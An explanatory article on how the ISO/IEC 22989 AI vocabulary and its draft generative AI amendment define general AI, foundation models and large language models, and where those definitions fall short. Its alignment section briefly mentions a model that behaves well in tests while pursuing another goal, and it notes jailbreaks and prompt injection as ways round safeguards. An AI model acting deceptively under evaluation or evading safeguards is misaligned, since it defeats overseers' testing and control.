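# How formal AI terminology standards define general-purpose and foundation models

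## What is an AI terminology standard, and what does it govern?

A technical standard is a document that sets out a way experts have agreed to make, test, manage or describe something. A terminology standard, often called a vocabulary, defines terms for use in other standards and places no requirements on the people who build or sell the things it names. Welding and information security both have one. The main one for artificial intelligence is ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in July 2022.

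Every standard opens with a scope clause, which states the objects and organisations it covers. ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, *Information technology* (2022), states in its scope clause that it can be used for "the development of other standards" and to help interested parties communicate, and that it suits every type of organisation. The standard governs terminology and contains no tests to pass or safety measures to adopt.

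A committee that wants to set requirements for a kind of AI needs a name for it, and the committees that write AI standards tend to take their names from the 2022 vocabulary. That vocabulary has no entry for a foundation model or a general-purpose AI model, the large multi-use models behind today's chatbots.

### The committees

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which send experts to committees. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the international AI standards, including the AI vocabulary. ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat. Under the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the rules for all such committees, each country has one vote in a joint committee. National bodies that commit to working actively on a committee are its P-members, and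 others may follow its work as observers.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC share a committee for AI, JTC 21, which took over the international vocabulary for Europe. CEN approved it in June 2023 as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023 "without any modification", according to the endorsement notice reproduced in the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026). CEN's approval required the standards bodies of 34 countries to give the text the status of a national standard by December 2023 and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. This obligation applies to the standards bodies, and companies remain free to ignore the vocabulary.

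A standard's definitions depend partly on who drafts them. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025), a guide to the European process, explains that national committees admit government, industry and civil society, typically for a fee, and that CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft standards. It reports critics' objection that well-resourced technology companies come to dominate the system. It also notes that working groups may leave out very controversial material, which directly affects vocabularies. Because the experts are not allowed to disclose working drafts, an outsider can rarely tell whether a term is missing because nobody proposed it or because the group could not agree on it. The guide covers only JTC 21, but many of the same national bodies vote in SC 42, so its observations probably apply there in part.

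### From new project to published text

The current edition of Part 1 of the Directives took effect on 5 October 2026. As ISO (2026) explained in a letter to its members, it replaces the previous edition and three supplements, one of them for JTC 1. SC 42 wrote the 2022 vocabulary, and put the later draft amendment to a vote, under the older rules, so particular deadlines may have differed. The sequence in the new ISO/IEC text is this:

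| Stage | Document | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) commit experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | The working group reaches consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks; the chair judges whether there is consensus |
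| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies may vote, over six weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish within six weeks |

Both later votes pass if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes without technical comments, so a country that objects to a definition must explain in technical terms what is wrong with it if its vote is to count.

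Consensus at the earlier stages is less clear-cut than a vote. It means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leadership decides whether such opposition exists. Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they cannot veto. The Directives make the committee stage the principal one for considering national comments, so a country that wants different wording does best to ask for it there. No technical change is possible at the approval stage.

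A project has 36 months, a long time in AI, to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If it misses the deadline, ISO or IEC cancels it. Under the Directives, committees are also to prioritize standards that other standards depend on, which include vocabularies.

An amendment follows the same process but skips the ballot on new work, since the committee can open it by resolution. SC 42 took this route for draft Amendment 1 to the vocabulary, the generative AI amendment. ISO issued a corrected version of the vocabulary in December 2025, but ISO says corrections may only repair errors and ambiguities, so new terms need an amendment or a full revision. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German entry for the draft, lists the three groups responsible for it: a German committee on foundational standards, JTC 21 at the European level, and Working Group 1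 of SC 42 internationally.

The draft went to its enquiry vote between August and November 2025. For a sister amendment, ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) Amendment 1* (2025), voting ran from 25 August to 17 November. Its cover carries a warning that the draft is "subject to change" and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard before publication. An enquiry draft is a serious proposal, but its definitions can still change.

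The cover of the vocabulary amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), also bears the words "ISO/CEN parallel processing". Under the Vienna Agreement, which ISO and CEN concluded in 1991, the two organisations can circulate one text and vote on it in the same period. DIN votes in both, while ANSI votes only in ISO. Each organisation counts by its own rules, and if both approve, the wording becomes an international and a European standard together. Lithuania's register of standards projects lists an enquiry on CEN's *Information technology* (2025), the European counterpart of the draft, from 12 September to 6 November 2025. The entry shows zero comments, so the formal right to comment on the definitions may have gone unused there, although comments may have come in by other routes.

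### How a vocabulary enters other standards

A vocabulary has no effect until somebody uses it, and the main mechanism for this is the normative reference, set out in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which covers drafting. Under the 2021 edition, the second clause of a standard lists the documents it cites in a way that makes some or all of their content part of its own requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work, lists the 2022 vocabulary there. Its third clause applies the vocabulary's terms and adds some of its own. Readers of ISO/IEC 42001 have to look up the definition of "AI system" in the vocabulary.

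If a standard cites "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", only that edition applies, and a later amendment has no effect on the citing standard until its committee updates the citation. If it cites "ISO/IEC 22989" without a year, the latest edition applies, including any amendments. So the generative AI amendment, once published, would apply immediately to standards with undated citations, but to those with dated citations only after their committees update them.

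Drafters can also copy a definition and credit its source, in which case the wording stays the same even if the source later changes. The 2022 vocabulary has no normative references, but SC 42 copied some of its definitions this way. The entry for "automatic" comes from an older information technology vocabulary, with "equipment" changed to "system", and the entry for "model" comes from a 2006 standard on simulated environments.

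The substitution rule in Part 2 requires drafters to write a definition so that it can replace the term in a sentence. The 2022 vocabulary, for example, defines "continuous learning" as "incremental training of an AI system" that goes on while the system is in operation. If another standard contained the requirement "the provider shall log all continuous learning", the provider would have to log all incremental training of an AI system that goes on while the system is in operation. The definition contains another defined term, "AI system", which a reader can replace in the same way. If SC 42 changed its definition of "AI system", the requirements of every standard that relied on it through an undated reference would change too, even if their wording stayed the same.

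The other rule is that a definition may not contain a requirement or take the form of one. SC 42 could not define a foundation model as "a model that developers shall test for dangerous capabilities". It would have to define the model in the vocabulary and put the testing duty in a different standard. The rule allows numbers and limits. "Model trained with more than a given amount of computation" would be a permissible definition, since it only sorts models into two groups without imposing a requirement. A vocabulary without thresholds therefore reflects a choice, or an omission, by its drafters.

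In Europe, an ISO/IEC term can end up in a standard that inspectors use to judge products. The European Commission may ask CEN and CENELEC for standards to support a law such as the EU's AI Act. If the Commission finds the result satisfactory, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows it is then presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Pouget and colleagues note that CEN and CENELEC usually try to build on existing ISO/IEC work when they write these harmonised standards. Using the standards is voluntary, and the Act has its own definitions.

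### Models and systems

Much of the dispute over AI definitions concerns the difference between a model and a system, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A language model is a large set of numbers, fitted to text during training, that a computer uses to predict how a passage continues. It has no chat window, user accounts or rules about whom it serves. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI took a model from its GPT-3.5 series, placed it behind a chat interface with content filters, and released the result as ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the system, meaning the product people use, and the model is its trained component. Other companies could build on models from the same series, and their products were different systems containing similar models.

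The 2022 vocabulary roughly separates AI systems from models. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have set, and a note adds that such a system can use AI techniques to develop a model for carrying out tasks. It defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data". This definition is broad enough to include a cardboard model of a bridge, although other clauses deal specifically with trained models.

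The distinction between models and systems determines who is responsible for each duty. A duty on systems falls on whoever assembles the product, perhaps a small firm that bought access to a model and cannot look inside it, while a duty on models falls on the developer who trained the model. A weakness in one model can also appear in hundreds of systems, and someone who checks those systems one at a time may not trace it back to the model.

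### Three words for large models

Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They used it for models trained on broad data that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks, such as OpenAI's text model GPT-3 and Google's BERT. Older names seemed too narrow to them because "language model" left out models of images and "self-supervised model" named only a way of training. They chose "foundation" to convey that such a model is incomplete on its own and that much depends on it. The ISO/IEC vocabulary appeared eleven months after the paper.

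"Frontier model" came into policy debate two years later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, used the term for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper argued that such models are hard to regulate by ordinary means because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities spread quickly. In the same month, four AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum and used the term for models that surpass the most advanced ones in existence. Ordinary use now mostly follows the second sense, in which a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. A model can therefore be called frontier whether or not it is dangerous, and it loses the label as newer models overtake it.

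"General-purpose" has no comparable founding paper. Economists had long written of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and the phrase entered the negotiations on the AI Act in late 2021. The term describes the breadth of what a model does, while "foundation" describes its role as a base for other products and "frontier" describes how advanced it is. A modest language model that runs on a laptop may translate, summarise and write simple code. It is both a general-purpose model and a foundation model, but nobody in 2026 would call it a frontier model. A model that predicts protein structures better than any rival is not general-purpose, though some biologists would call it a foundation model. Lawmakers have since given "general-purpose" and "frontier" fixed legal meanings, which do not always match this usage.

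### Risk from use and risk from capability

Safety standards have traditionally started from a product's intended use. In a system that sorts job applications, for example, the main danger is unfair rejection. That danger comes from the task, and a crude model can do as much harm as an advanced one, perhaps more. An assessor asks who will use the system, on whom, and what happens when it makes a mistake. The AI Act takes the same approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. Pouget and colleagues report that the first batch of standards the Commission requested covers the duties of those systems' providers.

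Capability-dependent risk grows with what a model can do, whatever use the developer built or sold it for. For example, a company might license a language model to draft replies to customers, and the developer might then replace it with a more capable version that writes slightly better letters but can also find and exploit security flaws in other people's software. The intended use is unchanged, so an assessment that starts from it will find much the same risks as before, such as rude letters and wrong refunds. But a customer who gets the system to go beyond its assigned task, or a thief who copies the model, now has an attack tool. Because the danger comes from the model, it would also be present in every other product built on it.

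An assessor who works from intended use could in principle catch this by listing foreseeable misuse, but the list would have to cover everything the model can do. Nobody fully knows that for a general-purpose model, and each firm building on the model would have to make the list again. It is easier to assess the model once, before anyone builds on it. A standard requiring such an assessment would have to define which models it covers. Range of tasks alone would not be enough to distinguish them, because the laptop model and the one that breaks into computers can both translate, summarise and write code.

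## What does the 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary say about AI that can do many tasks?

The 2022 vocabulary comes closest to defining multi-purpose AI in its entry for "general AI", which ISO/IEC also call "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". The entry covers any AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". Its counterpart, "narrow AI", covers a system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem", such as a spam filter or a chess program.

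### How the definition works

If the defined terms in the entry for general AI are replaced with their definitions, the entry describes an engineered system that produces outputs for objectives people have set, and that addresses a broad range of actions required to achieve specific goals, with a satisfactory level of measurable result. This expanded version shows that generality belongs to a system. It also shows that the degree of generality depends on the words "broad" and "satisfactory", and the vocabulary gives no scale for either.

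An AI system's breadth is harder to judge because people count tasks in different ways. The vocabulary defines a task as an "action required to achieve a specific goal", and its examples differ greatly in size. One note mentions translations, synthetic data and navigating through a physical space, which are jobs in the ordinary sense. Another lists classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction, which are mathematical forms that a job can take. A program that translates between any two of a hundred languages could be counted as doing one task, translation, or 9,900, one for each ordered pair of languages. Similarly, a system that combined a spam filter, a fracture detector and a birdsong recogniser could be counted as doing one task, classification, or three.

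The entry for "performance" is even looser. It defines performance as a "measurable result", the same wording as in ISO's general vocabulary for quality management, and its notes allow the result to be qualitative and to concern anything from a process to a whole organisation. The entry does not specify who measures the result, with what test, or what score is enough. A student who wants the gist of a foreign article and a court that needs a reliable translation would require very different levels of performance. The definition makes no distinctions above the required level, so an adequate system and a superhuman one belong to the same class.

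The verb "addresses" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to what a system can do or to what its maker offers it for. General and narrow AI are therefore not strict opposites, although each entry has a note comparing it with the other. For example, a shop's customer-service assistant that runs on a large language model is narrow if the shop has focused it on refunds and deliveries. If it also writes competent computer code for any customer who asks, it arguably addresses a broad range of tasks as well. A chatbot that attempts everything and does it badly is neither, because its performance is unsatisfactory and it has no specific problem to solve.

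### A chatbot and the model inside it

A present-day chatbot such as ChatGPT, taken as a whole product, meets the definition of an AI system. It is an engineered system that generates content, and its users set objectives when they type requests, within limits the developer has chosen. However, the phrase "given set of human-defined objectives" reads more naturally for a product whose purpose was fixed at the design stage.

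The chatbot translates, summarises, writes code and answers questions about tax law, which is a broad range of tasks unless they all count as one task, predicting text. Its performance is uneven, but people pay for it and rely on it for daily work. That seems a fair test of "satisfactory", since the vocabulary provides no other. On this reading the chatbot is general AI, and also AGI, because the entry treats the names as synonyms.

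Most people in the field would not use "AGI" that way. According to Note 2 to the entry, the term is "often used in a stronger sense", for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can. That sense is not part of the definition, which sets a weaker test. ChatGPT probably passed the weaker test in November 2022, four months after the vocabulary came out. Two people could therefore cite the same entry and disagree about whether AGI exists, one relying on the definition and the other on the note.

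Other entries also fit the chatbot. It is "subsymbolic AI", because it learns from data and encodes information implicitly instead of following explicit rules. It falls under "cognitive computing", the category for systems that let people and machines interact more naturally. If it can browse the web and send emails, it is also an "AI agent", an automated entity that responds to its surroundings and acts to achieve its goals. None of these entries depends on how well the chatbot performs or how many things it can do.

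The language model inside the chatbot fits the very broad entry for "model". SC 42 added the words "or data" to the definition it had borrowed, which makes the fit clearer, since a language model represents patterns in a body of text. Another entry covers the machine learning model, a mathematical construct that produces inferences or predictions from input. The language model is probably also an "AI component", a functional element of an AI system. It cannot be general AI, because that term applies only to systems. The vocabulary has no term for a model with a broad range of uses.

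A language model is engineered, but its weights, the numbers that make it up, generate no outputs until software loads them and feeds them text, so the model alone is not an AI system. The first note to the entry for "AI system" also distinguishes a model from a system. The case for calling a model an AI system is stronger when a developer offers it through an API, a connection that lets other programs send it requests. The model and the software around it then form a system, which may well be general AI. A developer who only publishes the weights for download has released a model but not a system.

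Two products that use the same model can therefore fall into different categories. If a company uses the chatbot's language model to sort job applications, the sorting program is narrow AI, while the chatbot is general AI. An assessor using only these two categories could not record that the sorter contains a component with much wider abilities.

SC 42 could have defined a general model using concepts already in the vocabulary. The vocabulary describes test data as data "used to assess the performance of a final model", so models as well as systems can have performance. The definition could have combined a model, a range of tasks and a level of performance, although the terms "broad" and "satisfactory" would still have been vague.

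### Does clause 5.2 change the classification?

The vocabulary also has a long clause that explains AI concepts in ordinary prose. Clause 5.2, on general and narrow AI, counts against calling the chatbot general, because it classes the AI systems of the time as narrow. It leaves open whether general AI will ever be technically feasible. The clause also covers the debate over whether a machine could understand the symbols it processes ("strong AI") or only manipulate them ("weak AI"). It leaves that question to philosophers and treats the distinction between narrow and general AI as more suitable for practical work.

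This is hard to reconcile with the definition. By July 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 had been available to outside developers for two years and could translate, summarise and answer questions. If the drafters considered it narrow, they must have meant something more demanding by "broad" or "satisfactory", perhaps close to the stronger sense in Note 2. Other parts of the document fit that interpretation. The introduction attributes the spread of practical AI partly to algorithms that match or exceed people "in particular tasks", and the clause on applications covers fraud detection, automated vehicles and predictive maintenance, each of which has a fairly definite purpose.

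However, a chatbot does not fit the entry for narrow AI either, because nobody can name the "specific problem" it addresses. The statement that current systems are narrow described the technology of 2022, and it can go out of date without any change to the definition. A standard that adopts the vocabulary's terms also adopts their definitions, and clause 5.2 at most helps to interpret them. The literal reading therefore seems better, though probably few of the drafters intended it, and an auditor who rejected it could cite clause 5.2 in support.

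The two readings give these results:

| Product or component | Literal reading of the entries | Reading guided by clause 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Narrow AI | Narrow AI |
| Program that sorts job applications, built on a language model | Narrow AI | Narrow AI |
| Chatbot running a small model on a laptop | General AI, if its answers are good enough | Narrow AI, though it has no specific problem to solve |
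| One of the most capable chatbots of 2026 | General AI | Unclear, because the clause describes the systems of 2022 |
| The language model without the product around it | A model, neither general nor narrow | A model, neither general nor narrow |

Neither reading helps much in singling out the most capable systems. Under the literal reading, they belong to the same class as the laptop chatbot, and under the stricter one, it is unclear whether any system counts as general AI.

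### Roles for the people and companies involved

Clause 5.19 also focuses on finished systems. It sorts the people and organisations around AI into roles, under the headings AI provider, AI producer, AI customer, AI partner, AI subject and relevant authorities. Broadly, a producer designs and develops products or services that use AI systems, and a provider supplies them. Partners do supporting work such as supplying data or auditing, and subjects are the people the system affects.

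These roles fit the chatbot well enough. The company that trains the model and runs the service is both producer and provider, and the user is a customer. If the user pastes in a relative's medical history, the relative is an AI subject. If a second firm then builds a legal research tool on the same model through an API, that firm is the producer and provider of its tool, and the original company becomes something like an AI platform provider, a type of provider whose services let others make AI products.

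The roles fit less well when a developer publishes a model's weights and runs no service. Clause 5.19 classes AI developers as a kind of producer and model designers as a kind of developer, so the people who made the model have a role. But it describes a model designer as someone who works from data and a problem specification. The developers of a general-purpose model have no single problem to specify, and may never learn which problems other firms use it to solve.

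Clause 6 has a similar gap. It describes the life cycle of an AI system, from inception through design, deployment and operation to retirement, but the vocabulary has no separate life cycle for a model. A general-purpose model can exist before anyone has thought of most of the systems that will contain it, and it may outlast many of them.

### Which words are missing

A commercial catalogue lists ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) at no charge, which is unusual for an ISO standard, so readers can check all this themselves. BABL AI's *ISO and IEC Release AI Definitions to the Public* reported on the release while the EU was still finalizing the details of the AI Act.

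The words "general-purpose", "foundation", "frontier" and "pre-trained" do not appear in the vocabulary's 35 entries for AI terms or in the headings in its table of contents. "Capability" does appear, in a note to the entry for "knowledge", according to which knowledge in an AI system does not imply "a cognitive capability". The note is a warning against attributing understanding to machines and does not address how much a system can do.

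The vocabulary has a clause on transfer learning, a family of methods that apply what a model learned on one problem to another. Bommasani and colleagues regarded transfer learning as the technique that makes foundation models possible. SC 42 had described the method by 2022 but had no term for the large reusable models that developers were building with it. Its draft generative AI amendment, on which SIST (2025) held a public enquiry in Slovenia until November 2025, would add one.

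The vocabulary covers capability in less detail. According to its introduction, categories of AI let people compare products for trustworthiness, robustness, resilience, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy. The list does not include the range or difficulty of the tasks a product can handle. The closest entry is "autonomy", which applies to a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. This capability matters for safety, but it is only one capability, and a system that cannot change its goals could still be very good at finding security flaws.

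### The corrected version and the European adoption

The corrected version of December 2025 changed none of this. The corrections are in the French edition, ISO/IEC's *Technologies de l'information — Intelligence artificielle — Concepts et terminologie relatifs à l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), and its foreword mentions only corrections to the translation from English. The catalogue page for ISO/IEC (2022) also gives the December 2025 date for the French text alone. Slovenia's national edition, reissued in July 2026, had "Corrected version 2025-12" in its title, but the English ISO/IEC text inside was still dated July 2022. The ISO catalogue also lists a second amendment in development, at an earlier stage than the one on generative AI.

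The cover of the corrected French edition carries the label "Document horizontal". ISO calls a document horizontal when its subject concerns several committees or sectors and the document helps keep their standards consistent. The label makes it more likely that committees outside SC 42, such as those for medical devices or road vehicles, will start from this vocabulary's terms, including general and narrow AI, before writing their own.

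CEN and CENELEC made the text a European standard by adding only a cover, a short foreword and the notice of endorsement. CEN approved it on 26 June 2023, twelve days after the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act with specific duties for providers of foundation models. The European vocabulary therefore did not include "foundation model", a term EU legislators were already using.

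National standards bodies then published the same text. BSI had already done so in September 2022, so in July 2023 it only had to renumber its edition from BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022 to BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023 (BSI, 2023). Slovenia's edition followed in November 2023. Outside Europe, the standards bodies of Japan, Australia, India and Brazil also have identical versions. CEN and CENELEC require their members to adopt a European standard "without any alteration", so Spain or Poland could not add an entry for general-purpose models to its national edition and would have to propose one to JTC 21 or SC 42.

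## How does the draft generative AI amendment define a foundation model?

Under the draft amendment, an AI model is a foundation model if it "can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks", whether those tasks belong to a single domain or to several. "Foundation model" is one of 17 new entries, and most of the others cover technical terms in generative AI, such as "token", "prompt", "diffusion model" and "transformer". The one-line abstract in DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) describes the amendment as the addition of terms relating to generative AI.

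Standards shops sell the 12-page draft and offer its opening as a free sample, which contains all the new entries and the first changes to the explanatory clauses. The sample of SIST's edition ends partway through clause 5.20, on generative AI. Clauses 5.21 to 5.24, also new, are available only to buyers, so any claim that the draft lacks something applies only to the public part.

### Taking the definition apart

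The word "can" makes the test depend on what people are able to do with the model, whatever its developer sells it for. This is clearer than the 2022 entry for general AI, where "addresses" could refer to either capability or intended use. A model licensed only for drafting emails is still a foundation model if it can also translate and write code. However, the general AI entry requires a "satisfactory level of performance", while the new entry sets no minimum, though presumably a model has to be of some use at a task before anyone "can" use it for that task.

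Adaptation usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Because of the "or", a model qualifies even if it is of little use until somebody adapts it. Without fine-tuning, for example, Google's BERT fills in missing words, which few people need, but developers could fine-tune it cheaply to sort documents or find answers in a text.

The definition gives no measure for "readily" and does not specify whose abilities count. A fine-tuning job that takes a well-equipped laboratory an afternoon may be beyond a hospital's IT department. If a company does not share its model's weights, others may be unable to fine-tune the model at all. Adaptation also gets easier as tools improve, so an unchanged model could become a foundation model years after its release.

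"Wide range of tasks" has the same weakness as "broad range" in the general AI entry. The draft's one hint about how to count tasks is a note to the entry for "large language model", which lists text generation, summarization, translation and classification as separate tasks. By that count, a translation program does one task however many languages it handles, and an image classifier retrained first for skin lesions and then for cracked turbine blades still does only classification. A language model that runs on a laptop and can do everything on the list does four tasks, but it is unclear whether four make a wide range.

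The last phrase, "one or more domains", clarifies that breadth within a single field is enough. It excludes nothing, because every task belongs to some domain. A protein model that biologists can adapt to predict structure, function and the effects of mutations would therefore qualify, even though it cannot write text. The catalogue summary that accompanies SIST's edition describes foundation models as serving "multiple domains", which would be a stricter test than the draft's.

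Note 1 to the definition describes a typical way to build a foundation model: applying supervised or self-supervised machine learning to a large amount of data. In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the data itself, as when a model is trained to predict the next word of a text. Because the note calls this approach "typical", neither the method nor the amount of data is a condition. Under Note 2, the uses of a foundation model need not involve generative AI. For example, a model that only converts documents into lists of numbers, so that a search engine can compare them, could be a foundation model.

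Note 1 also wrongly gives 3.3.20 as the entry number for self-supervised machine learning. That number belongs to "large language model", and self-supervised learning is two entries later. According to the cover, ISO circulated the draft "as received from the committee secretariat", so such errors are to be expected.

### A model "used in an AI system"

The draft also adds an entry for an AI model, which it defines as a model "used in an AI system". Every foundation model is an AI model, so it has to meet this condition. With the defined terms replaced by their definitions, a foundation model is a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something. It is used in an engineered system that produces outputs for human objectives, and people can use it for a wide range of actions or readily adapt it to them.

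That expanded version does not require machine learning. A digital road map represents a system of roads. If a route-planning program counts as an AI system, the map inside it is an AI model, and people can also use the map to schedule deliveries, choose sites for ambulance stations or look for a house near a school. Read literally, the definition makes the map a foundation model. This is surely not the intended reading, and the entry's position among the machine learning terms counts against it, but the wording does not rule it out.

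The words "used in" cause a more practical problem. Training a large model can take months. If "used in" means "in use now", the model is not an AI model during that time, so it cannot be a foundation model either, however capable it already is. The same is true of weights that a developer has published for download but nobody has installed. They would become an AI model when someone builds a product with them, possibly without the developer knowing, and stop being one when the last such product shuts down.

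In practice, even this strict reading would cover most models fairly early. Developers test partly trained versions of a model, using software that loads the weights, feeds in questions and collects the answers. That software is arguably an AI system. A company that uses a new model only in-house, to write its own code, is also using it in an AI system, because the 2022 definition does not require anyone to sell the system. But classifying a model at the testing stage depends on whether the test software counts as a system, and a developer who wanted to avoid a duty would argue that it does not.

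A looser reading avoids all this. The phrase "used in an AI system" may describe the kind of model meant, whether or not anyone is using a particular one, just as a valve "used in central heating" is still that kind of valve while it sits on a shop shelf. The drafters probably meant this. The EU's AI Act avoids the ambiguity by defining a general-purpose AI model partly as one that can be integrated into other systems, and SC 42 could remove it with a similar phrase, such as "intended for use in".

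The choice of reading would matter most for duties that apply early in a model's life. For example, if a standard required developers to protect a foundation model's weights against theft from the start of training, the requirement would not apply under the strict reading until somebody first used the model in a system. A thief could have copied the weights by then.

### Language models and generative AI systems

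The draft's entry for a large language model does not have this problem, because it builds on the older entry for a machine learning model, which has no condition about use. The draft defines a large language model as a machine learning model that "encodes the functioning of natural language" with a large number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and helps with a variety of language tasks. Under the strict reading of "used in", a half-trained chatbot model would therefore already be a large language model but not yet a foundation model.

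The entry for large language models is the only one for a type of model that makes size part of the definition, but it gives no figure. The largest version of BERT had about 340 million parameters in 2018, which seemed large at the time. Phones can now run models roughly ten times that size. A note to the entry adds that such models can use large amounts of data and "require significant compute to train". This is the only mention of computing power in the 17 entries. Because a note only explains a definition, a model of the same size trained with little computing power would still be a large language model.

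The entry describes language abilities, such as translating and summarising. An assessor worried about dangerous capabilities would care more about whether the model can find security flaws in software or help plan an attack, which are not language-processing tasks in the usual sense. A model with these abilities is still a large language model, but the definition gives no reason to look for them. The draft also does not relate "large language model" to "foundation model". One entry requires "a variety" of tasks and the other "a wide range", and it is unclear whether the difference is deliberate.

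The draft defines a generative AI system as an AI system based on techniques and models "that aim to generate new content", such as text, audio, code or images. Under a note to the entry, new content includes new ways of expressing existing information, so a program that only summarises reports is generative. The opening of clause 5.20 gives a story generator and a question-answering system as examples. It also states that the existing information can come from the user's input, the data behind the model, or an outside source such as a database.

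A system counts as generative AI based on the kind of output it produces, regardless of how difficult or dangerous that output is. A program that writes limericks qualifies, as does one that writes working malware. A generative AI system does not have to contain a foundation model. For example, a system that only draws imaginary faces is generative, but its model probably does too few tasks to be a foundation model.

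The new entries classify some familiar models like this:

| Model | Foundation model? | Large language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that a company trained only to catch spam | No | No |
| Protein model that biologists adapt to many kinds of prediction | Yes, because one domain is enough | No |
| BERT, from 2018 | Yes, because developers can readily adapt it | Yes, if 340 million parameters is a large number |
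| Small language model on a laptop | Yes, if its tasks make a wide range | Yes, with the same doubt about size |
| Model inside a leading chatbot of 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| The same chatbot model halfway through training | Only on the looser reading of "used in" | Yes |

### How the wording differs from the 2021 definition

When Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term in 2021, they made broad training data part of its meaning and described large-scale self-supervised learning as the general method. The draft moves training into a note and replaces broad data with a "large amount" of it. A large amount of data isn't necessarily broad, since a weather model can learn from an enormous archive of similar measurements. But the change makes the definition easier to apply, because an assessor can test what a model can do, whereas developers often keep the details of their training data secret.

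The draft also adds the words "used for". The Stanford group had written mainly about adapting models, but by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were giving models new tasks by typing a request. It would have been odd to exclude a model because it needed no adapting.

The Stanford group's paper also attributed two general consequences to foundation models. One was emergence, the appearance of abilities that nobody had designed. The other was homogenization, where many products are built on the same few models and share their defects. Both are reasons to treat the underlying model as a source of risk in its own right. Neither the paper's definition nor the draft entry mentions them.

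Neither definition sets a minimum level of capability. SC 42 follows academic usage here. The researchers who coined the term were naming a new way of building AI and did not need to decide which of the resulting models might be dangerous.

### No capability level, compute figure or risk class

The public part of the draft does not include a scale of capability, specify an amount of training computation or define a class of higher-risk models, although the drafting rules would have allowed a threshold. It also does not use the words "frontier" or "general-purpose".

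The amendment's subject partly explains this. SC 42 set out to add terms for generative AI and included "foundation model" as one of them, although Note 2 shows that the committee knew the idea was wider. Leaving out thresholds is also defensible, because an amendment takes about three years and a figure chosen at the start might look arbitrary by publication. That does not explain why the amendment lacks a category defined only in words, such as models near the highest capability of their time, which would not go out of date in the same way.

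The chapters for sale may cover risk in more detail. The catalogue summary has a heading for risks and challenges, which covers hallucination (output with no basis in the source data) and two ways of getting round a system's safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injection. It refers readers to ISO/IEC 27090, a draft on security threats to AI systems. Both weak and strong models can have these faults, so discussing them would not separate the most capable models from the rest.

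The draft does not change clause 5.2, on general and narrow AI, or clause 5.19, on roles, though both fit foundation models badly. If the amendment is adopted in this form, the vocabulary will define a model that can do a wide range of tasks while still describing current systems as narrow AI and assuming that a model designer starts from a particular problem. The definition of general AI also stays the same, and the public text does not explain how such a system relates to a foundation model.

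### The sentences on alignment

The draft adds two sentences about AI alignment to clause 5.18, which covers AI's effects on society. The first describes alignment as the effort to ensure that "AI system use and outcomes" match human values, human expectations and "human-centric objectives". The second describes safety alignment as the part of this work that puts safeguards into the system and its use.

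AI safety researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean that a model is trying to do what its developers or users want. In that sense, a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing some other goal would be misaligned, even if it had not yet done any harm. The draft sentence is about use and outcomes, so it would barely cover such a model until the outcomes went wrong. It also covers failures unrelated to the model's goals, such as a customer using a sound product to harass someone. It does not address whose values count when people disagree.

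The draft's description of safety alignment similarly emphasizes safeguards "within the AI system and its use", which would include a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a rule about who may have an account. Researchers commonly use the term for training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Under the draft's description, a company could improve the safety alignment of its chatbot without changing the model, but the filter and account rules would not apply to a stolen copy of the weights.

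Both sentences are in the explanatory part of the vocabulary, and neither term is among the 17 new entries, so a standard that adopts the vocabulary's definitions would not automatically adopt these descriptions.

### The companion amendment and the timetable

Besides the vocabulary, SC 42 is amending ISO/IEC 23053, a general framework for describing AI systems that use machine learning. This draft amendment is also called "Generative AI". It is only five pages long, and its free sample ends in the foreword, before any technical content. The vocabulary draft refers readers to ISO/IEC 23053 for more on self-supervised learning and on generative adversarial networks, which pair a program that makes samples with one trained to detect the fakes. Judging from these references, the draft amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 may well cover similar techniques.

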